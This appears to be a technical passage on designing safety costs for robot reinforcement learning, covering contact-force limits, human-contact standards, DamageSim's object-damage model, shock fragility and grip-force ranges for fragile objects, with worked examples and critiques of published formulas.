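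*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, recommends limiting force, its rate of change, and impulse together, with separate limits for fragile surfaces or particular phases of a task. For example, the blow would exceed a force limit of 50 N, and the scrape would exceed an impulse limit of 5 N·s.

### Which contacts to allow

A robot that must never touch anything can't pick anything up. Since the simulator lists contacts by pairs of bodies, the designer can give each pair its own limit and charge only for the excess:

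c = Σ max( Fᵢⱼ − Lᵢⱼ, 0 )

The sum covers all pairs of touching bodies, Fᵢⱼ is the force between bodies i and j, and Lᵢⱼ is the largest force the designer allows between them. For a robot that pushes a door open while holding a mug, L might be 20 N between the fingers and the mug, 30 N between the forearm and the door, and 0 N between the base and the door.

The list of pairs has to change during the task. Once the robot has lifted the mug, the mug is in effect part of the robot, and a cost that covers only the robot's own body will not register the mug striking a shelf. When the robot puts the mug down, contact between the mug and the table is permitted again.

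Yang and colleagues use a simpler scheme, with a known set of objects that the robot may touch. In their tasks, the robot pushes a box past obstacles to a goal, and the cost function penalizes contact with the obstacles but not with the box. Without a limit on the force applied to the box, ramming it incurs no greater penalty than nudging it.

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to pick a small object, such as a screw, off a person's open palm, where contact is nearly unavoidable. They treat 50 N on the hand as the limit of comfort and include the contact force, F, in the reward. Their formula has separate branches for forces below and above the limit, but both simplify to 50 − F, so the reward falls at the same rate on both sides and becomes negative above 50 N. A touch of 10 N adds 40 points, and one of 60 N subtracts 10.

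Reaching the object also earns 500 points, and the final version of the reward doubles the force term, so the sum of the two terms stays positive up to 300 N, six times the 50 N limit. Even so, the policy trained with the final version exceeded the limit in only 0.2% of simulated episodes, compared with 13% with the force term at single weight and 52% without it. The final version also has terms for smooth movement and for smaller steps near the hand.

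### Corners and blind spots

Zhang and colleagues' two collision rules in Safety-CHORES assign a cost to a collision only when the robot also meets a condition on where it is or what it has seen.

The corner rule targets robots that drive into a confined space and get stuck or keep bumping into things. Its pseudocode uses a map of points on the floor:

1. Count the points near the robot that it can reach, N.
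2. Count the points near the robot that it cannot reach, M.
3. Report a violation if N/M is at or below a threshold and the robot has collided.

Beside a long straight wall, the robot can reach about half of the surrounding points, so N/M is about 1. In a right-angled corner it can reach about a quarter of them, so N/M is about 0.33. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore detect corners but ignore collisions with flat walls. "Near" means within a radius r, but the pseudocode compares the squared distance with r instead of r², so a setting of 0.25 m would produce a circle with a radius of 0.5 m. The rule adds a cost of 1 at every step that violates it, so a robot that pushes into a corner for 50 steps accumulates a cost of 50.

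The blind-spot rule reports a violation when the robot hits an object that is outside its current view but in the program's queue of recently seen objects. Reversing into a chair that the robot saw ten steps ago adds 1 to the cost, while hitting one it never saw adds nothing under this rule. This is defensible if the purpose is to train memory, since the policy had no information about the unseen chair. But it also lets a robot lower its cost by looking around less before it reverses.

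Taken literally, neither rule applies when the robot drives into a chair in full view in the middle of a room. This gap seems not to matter for walls and doors. Zhang and colleagues checked their original rules against simpler ones, including rules that covered any collision with a wall and any case of getting stuck in or repeatedly hitting a doorway. The original rules had already flagged 100% of the wall violations and 99.2% of the door violations. Zhang and colleagues did not run the same check for furniture.

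Collisions make up nearly all of the cost in Safety-CHORES. The SPOC policy that Zhang and colleagues started from had an average cumulative cost of 13.3, of which 7.5 came from corners and 5.1 from blind spots. Safety training reduced the corner cost by 93%, to 0.5, and the blind-spot cost by 78%, to 1.1. A likely reason the blind-spot cost fell less is that a policy has to remember a blind spot, whereas it can often recognise a corner in the current image.

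### Charging before contact

A contact flag stays at 0 until impact. If a gripper moves at 1 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², it needs 10 cm to stop. At 5 cm from a vase, it can no longer avoid a collision, but the flag is still 0. In training, the cost arrives several steps after the action that made the collision unavoidable, and the algorithm needs many episodes to identify that action. A flag also gives the same score to a path that clears the vase by 1 mm and one that clears it by 20 cm, although on a real robot a small error could turn the 1 mm gap into a collision.

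Lyu and colleagues charge for near misses with a safety margin, qₖ(sₜ), for each type of hazard k. For obstacles, the margin is the clearance minus the smallest allowed gap. For contact, it is the allowed force minus the measured force, and for robots with two arms, the distance between the arms minus a minimum spacing. Each margin has a soft threshold εₖ above 0, which divides states into three zones:

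- safe: qₖ ≥ εₖ;
- warning: 0 ≤ qₖ < εₖ;
- violation: qₖ < 0.

The cost starts in the warning zone and grows as the margin shrinks:

cₖ(sₜ) = gₖ( max(0, εₖ − qₖ(sₜ)) )

Here gₖ is a function that never decreases and is never negative. The cumulative cost, CC, adds up all hazards and steps with severity weights wₖ:

CC = Σₜ Σₖ wₖ cₖ(sₜ)

Risk exposure time (RET) is the number of steps in which at least one margin is below its soft threshold. Lyu and colleagues also compute it separately for each hazard.

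Suppose a gripper passing an obstacle must stay at least 5 cm away, and the soft threshold is 10 cm. Let g(x) = x and the weight be 1.

| Step | Clearance (cm) | Margin q (cm) | Zone | Cost | Contact flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 | Safe | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | Safe | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | Warning | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | Warning | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | −1 | Violation | 11 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 4 | Warning | 6 | 0 |
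| 7 | 16 | 11 | Safe | 0 | 0 |

The cumulative cost is 27 and the exposure time is 4 steps, although the gripper never touches anything. The cost begins at step 3, two steps before the violation, so training can penalise the approach.

A gripper that stays 12 cm from the obstacle for nine steps also has a cumulative cost of 27, but its exposure time is 9 steps and it never breaks the limit. If g squares its input instead, the close pass has a cumulative cost of 215 and the long one 81. The shape of g therefore affects whether a brief, close pass or a long, distant one has the lower cost. The ForesightSafety-VLA paper gives no values for gₖ, εₖ or wₖ, so its cumulative costs are hard to interpret on their own. Yang and colleagues use a square in the path planner that steers their robot around obstacles. They set its distance threshold at or above the required gap to allow for errors in perception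 and steering.

Lyu and colleagues use one episode, in which a robot arm lifts a pot, to show what exposure time adds. The arm completes the task, but at least one margin is below its soft threshold for 62% of the episode.

| Hazard | Share of episode below soft threshold | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to obstacles and boundaries | About 60% | Yes |
| Heat | About 40% | No |
| Contact force | About 5% | No |
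| Any of these | About 62% | Yes |

A success rate would count this episode as a success, and a list of violations would contain only a boundary violation near the middle. The shares also imply that the hazards overlapped, since the arm was near heat but not near a boundary for at most 2% of the episode. In the overlapping steps, the cumulative cost includes both hazards, while the exposure time counts each step once. It is harder to say whether 62% is alarming, because doubling the soft thresholds would raise the figure without any change in the robot's movements, and some time near a hot pot may be unavoidable for a robot that has to lift it. The exposure of a careful human operator doing the same task would be a useful comparison.

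Margins based on distance alone also ignore speed. In the example above, a gripper 8 cm from an obstacle has a margin of 3 cm whether it is standing still or moving towards the obstacle at 1 m/s. Subtracting the stopping distance helps. If the gripper can brake at 5 m/s², the margin is still 3 cm at rest, but falls to 0.5 cm at 0.5 m/s and to −7 cm at 1 m/s.

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extend this idea for cars on slippery roads. A state counts as safe only if some sequence of steering and braking would keep the car from colliding or skidding for a set time, whatever disturbances occur. Computing this exactly is infeasible for a realistic car, so they estimate it from driving data.

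### Robots that hit themselves

A robot with two arms can collide with itself, or hit one arm with an object that the other is holding. Fixed margins work poorly here because many two-armed tasks, such as passing a screwdriver from one hand to the other, require the arms to come close together.

In *CoFreeVLA*, Liu, Ou and Zhang (2026) instead predict whether the planned movements will end in a collision. Their risk estimator, a neural network, receives the positions of both grippers, features from the camera images and the next 16 planned actions. It outputs a collision risk between 0 and 1, the smallest distance expected between the arms or between an arm and a held object, and the time until a collision. They generated 200,000 simulated examples, labelled them with a geometric collision checker and trained the network on 80% of them, keeping the rest for calibration and testing. They then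 trained it further on 350 runs of the real robot.

At each step, the system generates several candidate plans and picks the one with the lowest predicted risk, r. What it does next depends on r:

- up to 0.30, the robot carries out the next action at full speed;
- between 0.30 and 0.85, it slows down by a factor of 1 − r/0.85, so a risk of 0.5 reduces its speed to 41%;
- above 0.85, it stops and searches for a short movement that lowers the risk, resuming the task only when the risk has stayed at or below 0.30 for several cycles.

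The gap between the thresholds for stopping and resuming keeps the robot from switching back and forth. In a test without this gap, the system blocked 22% of steps instead of 10%. Liu and colleagues also use the predicted risk as a penalty in training, by giving less weight to high-risk examples when they fine-tune the policy.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on a real two-armed robot with six policies and five tasks, running 30 trials for each combination. The average share of trials with a self-collision fell from 0.54 to 0.23, and the average success rate rose from 0.45 to 0.61. Collisions fell for every policy on every task. For one policy, RDT-1B, they added the components in turn. The collision rate was 0.62 without the system, 0.42 with stopping alone and 0.34 once the robot could also move back to a safer position. Adding fine-tuning and the predictions of distance and time lowered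 it to 0.25. Stopping alone accounted for about half of the total reduction, but with it the robot recovered and finished its task in only 31% of blocked episodes, compared with 82% under the full system.

The collision rate records only whether contact occurred, so a light brush between the grippers counts as much as a crash. The system can also stop safe movements. In one trial, the robot had to pull the cap off a pen, which required its grippers to be close together. The estimator classified this closeness as dangerous, so the robot backed away and failed the task, which the same policy had completed without the system. Liu and colleagues suggest setting thresholds separately for each task.

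### Contact with people

Designers can take limits for contact between robots and people from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued in 2016 for industrial robots working alongside people. It lists a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body. For sustained contact, the force limit is 140 N on the hand and 65 N on the face. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification generally allows at least twice as much, because tissue tolerates brief loads better. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces the limits partly to a University of Mainz study that measured where pain begins in 100 healthy adults across 29 regions of the body.

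The limits mark the onset of pain, which comes well before injury. DGUV (2019), the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, noted that most of the limits were provisional because no complete, verified set existed when ISO published the specification.

In February 2025, ISO added limits for human contact to ISO 10218-2, its main standard for industrial robot installations. The limits appear as guidance, in an annex marked "informative" (ISO, 2025). *Collaborative Safety*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, lists June 2025 as the start of work on a successor to the 2016 specification, a new document about biomechanical thresholds. These documents are only a reference point for home robots, because ISO 10218-2 does not cover household consumer products or service robots that the public can access.

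A robot cannot observe the force of an impact before it happens, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. The usual model treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The robot's effective mass, m_R, is the mass a person would feel at the point of contact, and it depends on the posture of the robot's arm. The body part has effective mass m_H and tissue stiffness k, and the robot approaches at speed v. Zanella and colleagues derive the limit as follows.

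1. The spring is most compressed when both masses move at the same speed. By conservation of momentum, that speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H).
2. By then, the two masses have lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).
3. The spring has stored this energy. When the force reaches its limit F, the stored energy is F²/(2k), which is the permitted energy.
4. Setting the two energies equal gives v_max = F / √(kμ).

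ISO/TS 15066 gives a hand an effective mass m_H of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N per millimetre. With a robot of 3 kg, the reduced mass μ is 0.5 kg. An impact limit of 280 N permits 0.52 joules (J) of energy, and so a speed of about 1.4 m/s. A hand trapped against a table cannot recoil, so m_H is effectively infinite and μ rises to 3 kg. With the limit for sustained contact, 140 N, the permitted energy is 0.13 J and the speed limit drops to 0.30 m/s. Zanella and colleagues recommend this stricter calculation wherever trapping is possible, and point out that the specification changes only the force limit in such cases, not the masses.

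The permitted speed also depends on the contact area. Multiplying a pressure limit by this area gives a force limit, so halving the area halves the permitted speed, and a robot may have to slow down when it picks up a screwdriver.

Mulkana and colleagues use a filter on their real robot that caps the gripper's kinetic energy at 0.30 J, whatever the policy commands. With an effective mass of 0.93 kg, this corresponds to a speed of √(2 × 0.30 / 0.93) ≈ 0.80 m/s. They argue that the cap guarantees a force below 50 N, but the spring model does not support this. With the hand stiffness from ISO/TS 15066, 0.30 J could produce about 210 N on a trapped hand, and staying below 50 N would require a speed of at most about 0.19 m/s. The measured force stayed below 10 N in 360 handovers with 12 participants, probably more because the policy had learned to approach gently than because of the cap.

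These limits can't be converted directly into costs because they don't specify how bad it is to exceed them. Suppose one robot presses on a hand with 160 N and another presses on a face with 85 N. Both exceed their limits by 20 N, so a cost per newton of excess force would be the same for both. Relative to the limits, the excess is 14% for the hand and 31% for the face. The specification contains no basis for choosing between these calculations, and neither shows how much worse 200 N on the hand would be than 160 N.

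The energy of a collision doesn't determine how large the penalty should be either. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle and a foam ball that deliver the same energy, but only the needle causes sharp pain. Setting the penalty properly would require data on how the probability and severity of injury rise with force for each part of the body. According to Zanella and colleagues, such data are largely missing for mild injuries, because most estimates come from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. Until better data exist, a designer can give contact above the limit its own cost function, with a budget at or near zero, to avoid weighing a bruised hand against a faster handover.

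## Turning force, heat and liquid into a measure of damage

To penalize damage, a designer needs a damage model, a formula that estimates harm from the forces, temperatures and liquids in the simulation. A cost for displacement would penalize a robot for knocking a cushion off a sofa, which does no harm, but not for squeezing an egg until it cracks, because the egg doesn't move. A cost for contact would apply whether or not the egg cracks, because the gripper has to touch the egg to pick it up.

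### Break thresholds

The simplest damage model is a single limit on force. AI2-THOR, a household simulator from the research institute Ai2, gives each breakable object, such as a cup, vase or laptop, its own limit based on how fragile it is. If the object collides with enough force to reach that limit, the simulator switches its flag from "not broken" to "broken". A glass cup shatters, while a laptop gets a cracked screen and can no longer be turned on, though the robot can still open, close and carry it. According to Ai2's *object state changes* page, a broken object stays broken until the scene resets.

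The flag makes a convenient transition cost, equal to 1 in the step when the flag changes and 0 otherwise. The cost is then 0 for the cushion and 1 for the vase, wherever they land. But a 49 N blow to a vase with a 50 N threshold adds no cost, so the robot gets no signal that it nearly broke the vase. The automatic rule also covers only collisions, so it would miss a gripper slowly crushing an egg. And since the simulator does not treat the shards as objects, a cost based on its object list can't register a robot driving through them.

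### How DamageSim computes mechanical damage

DamageSim, the part of OopsieVerse that computes damage, replaces the flag with a health value between 0 and 100. Balaji and colleagues built it for two household simulators, OmniGibson and RoboCasa, which use different physics engines. It uses only quantities that these simulators already compute, because robot simulators don't have the detailed material data that specialised software needs to simulate how a crack spreads through glass.

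It divides each object into links, which are rigid parts such as a laptop's screen and base. At every physics step, it does the following for each link.

1. Read the contact forces f₁, …, f_K on the link and the link's acceleration, a.
2. Split each force into a part along the acceleration, f∥ₖ = (fₖ · â) â, and a part across it, f⊥ₖ = fₖ − f∥ₖ. Here â is an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction of a.
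3. Add up the sizes of the parts: F∥ = Σₖ |f∥ₖ| and F⊥ = Σₖ |f⊥ₖ|.
4. Combine them into a load: ε = αF∥ + βF⊥.
5. Compute the damage from the load above a threshold E: d = Λ · max(ε − E, 0).

A knock accelerates an object in the direction of the push, so it appears in F∥. A squeeze from both sides leaves the object still, so it should appear in F⊥. Because the third step adds the sizes of the forces, the opposing forces of two fingers don't cancel, and 10 N from each finger gives 20 N. The weights α and β represent how sensitive the object is to each kind of force. A paper cup, for example, usually survives a fall better than a squeeze, so its β should be larger than its α. The damage rate, Λ, is the health lost per newton above the threshold.

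These are some of the published parameters. The last column, calculated from Λ, gives how far the load must exceed the threshold to destroy an undamaged object in a single step.

| Object | α | β | Threshold E | Rate Λ | Excess load that destroys it in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 1 | 0.5 | 15 N | 100 | 1 N |
| Bottle of wine | 1 | 0.5 | 50 N | 100 | 1 N |
| Plate | 1 | 0.5 | 50 N | 10 | 10 N |
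| Coffee cup | 1 | 0.5 | 150 N | 1 | 100 N |
| Box of crackers | 0.1 | 0.8 | 200 N | 1 | 100 N |
| Robot | 0.01 | 1 | 70 N | 0.2 | 500 N |
| Default | 1 | 1 | 30 N | 0.1 | 1,000 N |

For the most fragile objects, the model works as a break threshold. A wineglass is undamaged at a load of 15 N and destroyed at 16 N, so its health is almost always either 100 or 0. Health falls more gradually for sturdier objects. With the robot's α of 0.01, a 1,000 N blow along the direction of its acceleration adds only 10 N to the load and does no damage, while pressing steadily against a counter with 100 N removes 6 points of health per step. The parameters therefore protect the robot from jamming and pressing much more than from hard impacts.

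The split in step 2 uses the direction of the acceleration but ignores its size. Suppose a gripper holds the wineglass with 10 N from each finger. While the glass is at rest, all 20 N should count as a squeeze, so the load is 0.5 × 20 = 10 N and the glass is safe. If the arm starts to move the glass sideways, along the line between the fingers, the same 20 N counts as force along the acceleration. The load rises to 20 N and the formula gives damage of 100 × 5 = 500, although the grip has hardly changed. Even a tiny acceleration is enough to cause this, and objects in a simulated gripper tend to tremble. One remedy would be to count only the net contact force as the knock and the rest as the squeeze.

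The threshold must also cover the object's own weight, since the table's upward push is a contact force too. With the default parameters, a 5 kg object presses on the table with 49 N and would lose 1.9 points per step just by standing still. This may be why the threshold for a swivel chair is 500 N.

### An egg squeezed and dropped

Picking up an egg is one of the benchmark's tasks, but the published parameter tables have no row for eggs. In this example, all the numbers are invented:

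- the egg has a mass of 60 grams and a health of 100;
- α = 1 and β = 0.5;
- the threshold is 20 N;
- Λ is 1 point of health per newton of excess load;
- the physics step is 4 milliseconds (ms).

Two fingers squeeze the egg with 21 N each for 0.2 seconds, and it doesn't move. F∥ is 0 and F⊥ is 42 N, so the load is 21 N, which is 1 N above the threshold. The egg therefore loses 1 health point per step, and after the 50 steps in 0.2 seconds its health has fallen to 50.

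The egg then falls 32 cm and hits the table at 2.5 m/s without bouncing. Its momentum is 0.06 × 2.5 = 0.15 N·s. If the simulator stops the egg within one 0.004 s step, the force is 0.15 / 0.004 = 37.5 N, all of it in the direction of the acceleration. The damage is 17.5, which leaves the egg with a health of 32.5.

The formula doesn't account for the length of the time step. If the step is 2 ms instead of 4 ms, the same squeeze lasts 100 steps and does 100 points of damage, so the egg breaks instead of surviving at half health. The damage from a drop also depends on the step length, because stopping the egg in half the time takes twice the force.

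One can correct the squeeze damage by multiplying it by the step length, Δt, and giving Λ in points per newton-second. At a step length of 4 ms, Λ = 250 gives the same results as before. The table shows the damage to an initially undamaged egg, without capping it at 100.

| Physics step | Squeeze, as printed | Drop, as printed | Squeeze, with Δt | Drop, with Δt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ms | 25 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
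| 4 ms | 50 | 17.5 | 50 | 17.5 |
| 2 ms | 100 | 55 | 50 | 27.5 |
| 1 ms | 200 | 130 | 50 | 32.5 |

With the correction, the squeeze does the same damage at every step length. The damage from the drop still varies, but as the steps get shorter it approaches a limit of 250 × 0.15 = 37.5 instead of growing indefinitely. At that limit the damage depends only on momentum, so the force threshold has no effect. Treating impacts correctly would also require a realistic model of how the shell and the table deform during contact.

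The released code differs from the printed formula, so it may include a factor for the step length that the formula lacks. Balaji and colleagues mention that the code uses a single damage rate for heat and cold, where the formula has two. According to the *Installation* page from RobIn Lab, the University of Texas group behind OopsieVerse, the lab validated the software only on specific simulator versions. Anyone who changes the physics step should squeeze a test object for a fixed time at both settings and compare the loss of health.

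### Heat and liquid

The thermal formula has two thresholds, because an object can be too hot or too cold. If T is the object's temperature, the damage per step is

- Λ_hot · (T − T_hot) if T is above T_hot;
- Λ_cold · (T_cold − T) if T is below T_cold;
- 0 in between.

OmniGibson represents liquids as particles, and the fluid formula counts the particles, c, that touch a link:

d = Λ_fluid · max(c − C_fluid, 0)

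C_fluid is the number of particles the link can tolerate. Only the OmniGibson version of DamageSim has the heat and liquid models, because they need a simulator that tracks temperature and liquids.

| Object | Safe temperatures | Damage per degree outside them | Particles tolerated | Damage per further particle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | −20 to 40 °C | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Laptop | −20 to 50 °C | 0.1 | 20 | 5 |
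| Digital camera | −30 to 50 °C | 0.1 | 20 | 5 |

A laptop at 60 °C loses 1 point per step and is destroyed after 100 steps, while a robot at 60 °C loses 20 points per step and is destroyed after 5. If 25 particles of water touch the laptop, it loses 25 points per step and is destroyed after 4, so the robot has an incentive to move it away from the water quickly. A penalty that grows with each step is appropriate here, unlike for a glass that has already fallen, because longer exposure does more harm.

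Both formulas again count steps instead of seconds, so at 100 steps per second the laptop would last one second at 60 °C. The fluid formula also depends on the size of the particles. If a user halves their diameter to make the water look better, about four times as many will touch the same wet area. A film of 16 particles, which is harmless to the laptop, becomes one of 64 and does 220 points of damage in a single step. The thermal model can't represent a robot whose gripper is in the fireplace while its base stays cool, because OmniGibson stores only one temperature per object.

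### From damage to health and cost

DamageSim subtracts the damage computed by all three models from the link's health. An object's health is that of its worst link, so a laptop with a ruined screen and a perfect base has a health of 0. This is a sensible description of the object, since such a laptop is of little use.

Health lost in a transition makes a simple safety cost: cₜ = hₜ₋₁ − hₜ. Without discounting, the sum over an episode of T steps is

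Σₜ (hₜ₋₁ − hₜ) = h₀ − h_T

because the intermediate values cancel, as the distances did in the penalty for moved objects. The squeezed and dropped egg lost 50 and then 17.5 points, which add up to 67.5, the difference between 100 and 32.5. So a budget of 5 means that the egg may lose 5 points per episode on average. Discounting breaks this link, because later losses then count for less. In an appendix that restates the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, Balaji and colleagues describe the budget as the largest permitted loss of health, but the constraint they write down is discounted.

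The cost also counts damage beyond the point where an object's health reaches zero. A load of 115 N on the wineglass does 100 × 100 = 10,000 points of damage, although the glass has only 100 points of health. If this happens once in a thousand episodes, it adds 10 to the average cost. If the cost were based on lost health, it would add 0.1. Using lost health makes the cost easier to interpret and doesn't penalize the robot for pressing on something it has already destroyed.

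If an object's health is that of its worst link, a cost based on it leaves out damage to links that remain healthier. If a laptop's screen loses 30 points and its base then loses 20, the laptop's health is 70 after both accidents, so the second adds nothing to the cost. Adding up the losses of all links would count both accidents, but a robot with 20 links could then lose 2,000 points and an egg only 100.

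A cost based on lost health requires health to be part of the state. Two glasses can look the same and stand in the same place, but one may have a health of 100 and the other only 10 because of an earlier knock. A knock that does 30 points of damage then has a cost of 30 for the first glass and 10 for the second. A function of positions, speeds and forces alone would give both glasses the same cost, so DamageSim adds the health values to the simulator's state. Health must also be part of the state if the episode ends when an object's health reaches zero.

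However, DamageSim does not make damaged objects weaker. Its formulas use only the current force, temperature or amount of liquid, so a cracked glass withstands the same load as a new one. A designer could change this by multiplying the threshold by h/100. The egg at half health would then have a threshold of 10 N, and the squeeze that removed 1 point per step would remove 11. The policy would then need to know the egg's health to choose a safe grip. A simulator can include health in the policy's observations, but a real egg has no health reading.

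Health also has no effect on the simulated physics. An egg at zero health stays whole, and the robot can still put it in a bowl and complete the task. This makes it easy to add DamageSim to existing tasks, but the robot never has to deal with the consequences of breaking something, such as yolk on the counter.

### The damage boundary

Packaging engineers use two numbers to describe how hard a knock a product can survive. ASTM's *Standard Test Methods for Mechanical-Shock Fragility of Products, Using Shock Machines* (2023) sets out how to measure both:

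- critical velocity change, V_c: a knock that changes the product's velocity by less than this does not break it, however high the peak acceleration;
- critical acceleration, A_c: a knock whose peak acceleration is lower than this does not break it, however long the knock lasts.

The product breaks only if a knock exceeds both a critical peak acceleration and a critical velocity change. On a graph of peak acceleration against velocity change, the line between survival and breakage is called the damage boundary.

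*An Alternative Method for Determining the Damage Boundary Curve* (Lieberman, 1991) derives the two numbers from a simple model. The product is a rigid box with one delicate part attached inside by a spring, like a component on a television's circuit board. The part vibrates f times per second when disturbed, and it breaks when its own acceleration exceeds G.

1. A very short knock changes the velocity of the box by v before the part has had time to move. The part then swings on its spring with a peak acceleration of 2πf·v, so it breaks if v is greater than V_c = G / (2πf).
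2. During a long, steady push, the spring overshoots and the part's acceleration reaches twice that of the box. It therefore breaks if the acceleration of the box is greater than A_c = G/2.

Lieberman's example is a part that vibrates 20 times per second and breaks at 100 times the acceleration of gravity, which gives a V_c of 7.8 m/s and an A_c of 50 times gravity. The table shows knocks of constant acceleration just strong enough to break the part.

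| Duration | Acceleration (multiples of gravity) | Velocity change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 50 | 49 m/s |
| 25 ms | 50 | 12.3 m/s |
| 10 ms | 85 | 8.3 m/s |
| 5 ms | 162 | 7.9 m/s |
| 2.5 ms | 320 | 7.8 m/s |

A knock of 300 times gravity that lasts 2 ms leaves the part intact, while one of 60 times gravity that lasts 100 ms breaks it. A threshold on peak force would wrongly rank the first knock as more damaging. Lieberman calls it too simplistic to judge fragility by peak acceleration alone. DamageSim has the same problem when it models a wineglass, because a single time step above the threshold destroys the glass, however short the step is.

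Velocity change would be a useful addition to a simulator's damage model. The program can compare the object's velocity just before and just after the impact, and the result hardly depends on the length of the physics step. If the invented egg had a critical velocity change of 2 m/s, landing at 2.5 m/s on a hard tabletop would break it at every step length in the earlier table. A bounce increases the velocity change, because the speeds before and after the impact add up. The television in the example would break if it landed at 5.3 m/s and bounced back at 2.6 m/s.

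But the damage boundary doesn't account for crushing. An egg that a gripper squeezes in place has no velocity change or acceleration, so it would count as safe at any force. A model for household robots needs a measure like the damage boundary for knocks, as well as one like DamageSim's load for squeezes.

The spring model doesn't suit every object. Lieberman's example is an apple, which has no single delicate part. The model also ignores wear from repeated shocks. WESTPAK's *Product Fragility Analysis Made Easy* (2020), from a company that runs these tests, makes the same criticism but calls the method very conservative overall, partly because the test pulses are harsher than real impacts. DamageSim counts repeated knocks only if each one exceeds the threshold. With the egg's parameters, two knocks of 70 N break it, but a thousand knocks of 19 N cause no damage.

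### Setting the parameters

In DamageSim, the user enters the parameters for each object in the configuration file that also sets its position and size. Balaji and colleagues supply values for the objects in their experiments and recommend starting with those of a similar object and adjusting them. They say this requires no great expertise, since the aim is a reasonable stand-in for unsafe contact rather than an exact model of the material. All links of an object share the same values by default, but a user can, for example, make a laptop's screen more fragile than its base.

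The published values look more like settings than measurements. A beer bottle has a threshold of 15 N, the same as a wineglass, while a wine bottle has 50 N. This may not matter much for comparing two policies in the same simulator, but it matters more for working out how firmly a robot can safely grip a real bottle.

Unreal Engine, a game engine, can also calculate thresholds from the strength of a material and the area over which two pieces join. Epic Games' *Chaos EDamageEvaluationModel* documentation recommends this method as more realistic than setting thresholds by hand, which may need more tuning.

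The alternative is to test objects until they break. In the ASTM procedure, a technician fastens the product to a table that drops onto a surface of adjustable hardness. The first test uses pulses of at most 3 ms and raises the velocity change in steps of, for example, 0.13 m/s until the product fails. V_c is usually the midpoint between the last velocity change the product survived and the one that broke it. The second test uses longer pulses and raises the acceleration to find A_c. Most products need tests in several directions, because they are more fragile in some than in others. A product that will travel without cushioning may not need the second test, so the first may be enough for robots that handle uncushioned objects, such as a wineglass in a kitchen.

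The machine is expensive, so Lieberman proposed attaching an accelerometer to the product and dropping one specimen on concrete and another on a cushion, each from a height that just breaks it. The two measurements are enough to solve for f and G, which determine the whole boundary. The method works only for products that fit the spring model.

Measured damage thresholds vary, even in careful tests. In a trial with three types of packaged item, ASTM reports standard deviations of 0.17, 0.37 and 0.55 m/s for repeated tests in the same laboratory, all larger than the suggested step of 0.13 m/s. If a simulator gives every wineglass the same threshold, a policy could learn to stay just below it, where many real glasses would break. Drawing a new threshold for each episode would discourage this.

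An easier check is to compare outcomes. WESTPAK describes an early test in which a telephone had to survive nine out of ten falls of 76 cm onto a tile floor, roughly the fall it would take if someone pulled it off a desk. A designer could repeat this fall in the simulator and adjust the parameters until the simulated telephone survives as often as the real one. The adjustment would also compensate for some of the error from the physics step, as long as that step doesn't change afterwards.

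Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas only approximate fracture, burning and the behaviour of liquids, and that someone has to enter the parameters by hand. They suggest that language models could supply the parameters from general knowledge of objects. They also argue that their experiments show the approximations are good enough, but the real-robot experiments recorded visible outcomes, such as toppled bottles and spilled water, which can't show whether a wineglass breaks at 15 N or 50 N.

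## Gripping fragile objects without crushing or dropping them

A robot can drop an egg by gripping it too loosely or crush it by gripping it too tightly. If a safety cost penalizes only crushing, a policy can lower that cost by loosening the grip until the egg falls.

In *SAFE*, Wang, Kamat and Bhansali (2026) demonstrated both failures on a real robot arm. They gripped objects with a low motor current (50 mA), a high one (300 mA), and a controller that adjusts the current. These are the success rates for some of their objects, with 4 to 10 trials each.

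| Object | Weight | Low grip | High grip | Adjusted grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggshell | 4 g | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Potato chip | 2 g | 88% | 13% | 88% |
| Water bottle, nearly empty | 10 g | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Water bottle, full | 547 g | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Soap bottle | 178 g | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Over all 46 trials, the low grip succeeded in 72%, the high grip in 61% and the adjusted grip in 91%. The low grip broke no objects, and no objects slipped from the high grip. The eggshells weighed about a fifteenth as much as a whole egg, so the test doesn't show whether the low grip could lift a whole egg.

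### The range of safe grip forces

Suppose two fingers hold an object from opposite sides, each pressing with force N. The object's weight and its friction with the fingers determine the smallest N that keeps it from slipping.

1. To lift an object of mass m with upward acceleration a, the fingers must supply an upward force of m(g + a), where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s².
2. Friction lets each finger supply at most μN, where μ is the friction coefficient between finger and object. Two fingers supply at most 2μN.
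3. The object therefore slips unless N is at least m(g + a) / (2μ).

If the object breaks when each finger presses with more than F_c, the usable range is

m(g + a) / (2μ) ≤ N ≤ F_c

In *Quality and Processing Behavior of Egg White and Yolk*, Álvarez, Almendro-Vedia and Herranz (2026) tested supermarket eggs in the weight classes from 53 to 73 g, so 60 g is a reasonable value for m. Breaking strength depends partly on the hen's age. *Uterine transcriptome analysis reveals mRNA expression changes* reports averages of 46 N for eggs from 42-week-old hens and 37 N for eggs from 72-week-old hens. A careful designer would use 37 N or less.

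Wozniak, Kuchar and colleagues (2023) measured friction by gluing pieces of eggshell to a box and tilting a steel plate until the box slid (*Study on the friction coefficient between eggshells and powders*). With the lighter of two loads, the coefficient of friction μ averaged 0.51 on bare steel and 0.23 on Teflon-coated steel. The value for soapy steel below is invented.

| Finger surface | μ | Lowest force, egg held still | Lowest force, lifting at 5 m/s² |
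|---|---|---|---|
| Bare steel | 0.51 | 0.58 N | 0.87 N |
| Teflon-coated steel | 0.23 | 1.3 N | 1.9 N |
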